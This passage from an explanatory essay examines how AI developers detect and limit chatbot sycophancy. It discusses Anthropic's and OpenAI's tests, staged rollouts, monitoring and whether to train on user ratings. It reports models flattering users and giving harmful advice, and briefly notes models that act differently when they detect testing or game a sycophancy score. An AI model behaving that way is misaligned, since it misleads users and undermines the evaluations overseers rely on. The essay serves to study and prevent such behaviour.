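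Asking people some weeks later what they did and whether it helped would be a better measure. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) recommends follow-up interviews for this reason. These interviews are slow, many people will not reply, and those who acted on a false belief may still hold it. In the case of the tablets, the most informative measure would be the man's blood pressure, which a chatbot company should not collect without his consent. The company could instead pay for a study with doctors and volunteers before letting approval influence medical answers.

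### Tests that can block a release

The same Anthropic study is a useful guide to designing a sycophancy test. Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which different people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of these. The rate was 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality, so a developer that looked only at the average could easily underestimate the problem.

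Sycophancy also appeared in 18 per cent of conversations in which the user had pushed back, compared with 9 per cent of the others. A test with a single question therefore misses many failures. Anthropic built harder tests from real conversations, submitted through the feedback button, in which an earlier version of Claude had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue part of one of these conversations as if it had written the earlier replies itself. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

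Anthropic trained the newer model on invented conversations in which people pushed back or gave one-sided accounts. It warns that many other things also changed between the versions, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training. The grader was another Claude model, which may have missed kinds of flattery that both models share.

For the April chatbot, the developer also needs the test of 200 questions about medication. It could ask each question as three different users: one with no history, one whose stored memory shows distrust of doctors, and one who seems dependent on the chatbot. The second and third users matter because a model can give most people good advice but treat people differently if they seem easily influenced. Asking each question 20 times as each user would produce 12,000 answers. An AI grader could read them all, and a pharmacist could read the worrying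 ones and a random sample of the rest.

Before anyone sees the test scores, the developer should decide which results will block the release. Otherwise, a manager with a deadline can decide that a bad result is acceptable. The main drawback is delay, sometimes because of false alarms. The test will also miss any harm that nobody thought of, and a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledged this last limitation in tests of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

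### Releasing a version gradually

OpenAI moved all of ChatGPT's users to the sycophantic GPT-4o update in two days. If it had offered the update to only 1 per cent of them over that weekend, far fewer people would have received its worst advice. A small trial reveals common faults well, such as absurd praise, but it can miss rare ones. If a version gives a seriously harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no such answer.

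The trial also has to measure harm directly, since people may like harmful answers. Automatic graders can check random samples for sycophancy, as well as all conversations about a few dangerous subjects. Wider monitoring takes more computing power. In September 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external uses of GPT-6 Astra that involve tools, and said that this took significant computing power. A simple conversation about tablets might not involve tools, in which case that system would not cover it.

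If the developer finds a problem, it can change the system prompt within hours and then restore an older version of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model less than further training does. Restoring an older version helps only if that version is better, and it doesn't help anyone who has already acted on an answer. The developer could search its logs for people who had asked about stopping medication and show them a correction when they next open the app. That involves looking through sensitive conversations, but a correction could have reached the man before his stroke.

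### What OpenAI promised and what it did

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before launch, and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' opinions, sometimes let volunteers try a version before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

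There is good evidence that OpenAI acted on the first promise. For GPT-5, released that August, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. The A/B results matter more because they came from live use, and a model trained on a sycophancy score may learn to score well without becoming more honest. But those results were preliminary, and OpenAI was assessing its own product.

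In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. It said that working with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. These tests address more serious dangers than excessive praise, which suggests that OpenAI learned something from the reports of users' delusions.

A decision in August 2026 is harder to reconcile with the promises. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of ChatGPT's new default models, in simulated conversations about self-harm that were designed to be difficult. In these, 9.9 per cent of its replies failed to meet OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3 per cent for the previous default. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant but released the model because online tests had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would continue monitoring and investigate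 why the results differed.

This resembles the GPT-4o decision, when OpenAI let good results from real users outweigh an internal warning. One important difference is that the online tests in 2026 looked for harmful answers, whereas the 2025 test mostly showed what users liked. Simulated conversations may also exaggerate a problem. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, and OpenAI published no figures showing whether the online tests were large enough to detect a change. OpenAI had promised to block launches based on imperfect measurements even when A/B tests looked good, so it should have explained more fully why it didn't block this one.

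The August 2026 document covers emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results. Readers also cannot tell from such documents whether a behaviour problem has ever blocked a launch, because OpenAI writes them for models it releases.

### Should ratings stay out of training?

A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by never rewarding a model for users' approval, but it is hard to name a large company that has clearly chosen to do this. Anthropic came close in its work on personal guidance. It tested the new models on conversations that users had submitted through the feedback button, and trained them on invented scenarios in which another copy of Claude judged the answers against Anthropic's written principles. But this was one project, and Anthropic's policies allow it to train on chats that users have rated.

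Other developers, such as Cursor, do learn from users' reactions. ChatGPT has a router that chooses which model will answer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it continuously trained the router, partly on when users switched models and how often they preferred a response. The router doesn't write answers, but it could learn to choose a model that flatters users.

The best argument for using ratings is that developers don't know what people want as well as the people do. Han and colleagues point out that expert annotators follow rules written by researchers and may not share the priorities of everyday users. Jackson and colleagues add that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than to simulate the programmer. Excluding ratings also gives more power to the developer's staff and to AI judges, which can favour flattery too if they receive the wrong instructions.

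The best argument against training on ratings is that they are more valuable as an independent check, and they stop being independent once a developer trains on them. A developer that trains only on other signals can still use ratings to find failures. OpenAI does this with conversations that users have flagged for factual errors, and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 per cent fewer errors on them than an earlier model.

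The strength of each argument depends on how soon users can recognise a bad answer. Programmers soon notice broken code, so training on their reactions makes sense if the developer watches for tricks. For medical and personal advice, the safer policy is to give thumbs up no weight in training and to use thumbs down only to flag answers for staff to read. A campaign could then waste the staff's time, but it could not directly teach the model anything.

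### Who can carry out each safeguard

| Safeguard | Who can carry it out | How others can help |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice and records of origin | The developer, and any platform or annotation firm that supplies data | Regulators can require clear wording and inspect records |
| Account limits, trust weights and checks for coordination | The developer, or the platform that runs the accounts | Users can report a plan they have seen |
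| A ceiling on approval, and robust ways of combining ratings | The developer's training team | Researchers can test the methods on open models |
| Studies of long-term benefit | The developer, working with doctors or other specialists | Volunteers can agree to follow-up questions |
| Tests that can block a release | The developer's testers, if senior managers give them that power | Deployers can test the questions their own customers ask |
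| Gradual release, monitoring and rollback | The developer's product managers | Deployers can stay on an older version if the developer allows it, or switch the chatbot off |

A deployer that retrains the model on its own customers' ratings also takes on most of the developer's work. The pharmacy chain, for example, would have to limit each account's influence on training, decide how much weight to give approval, and test the retrained model before customers used it. If it couldn't do this properly, it could still collect ratings without training on them and have a pharmacist read the complaints.
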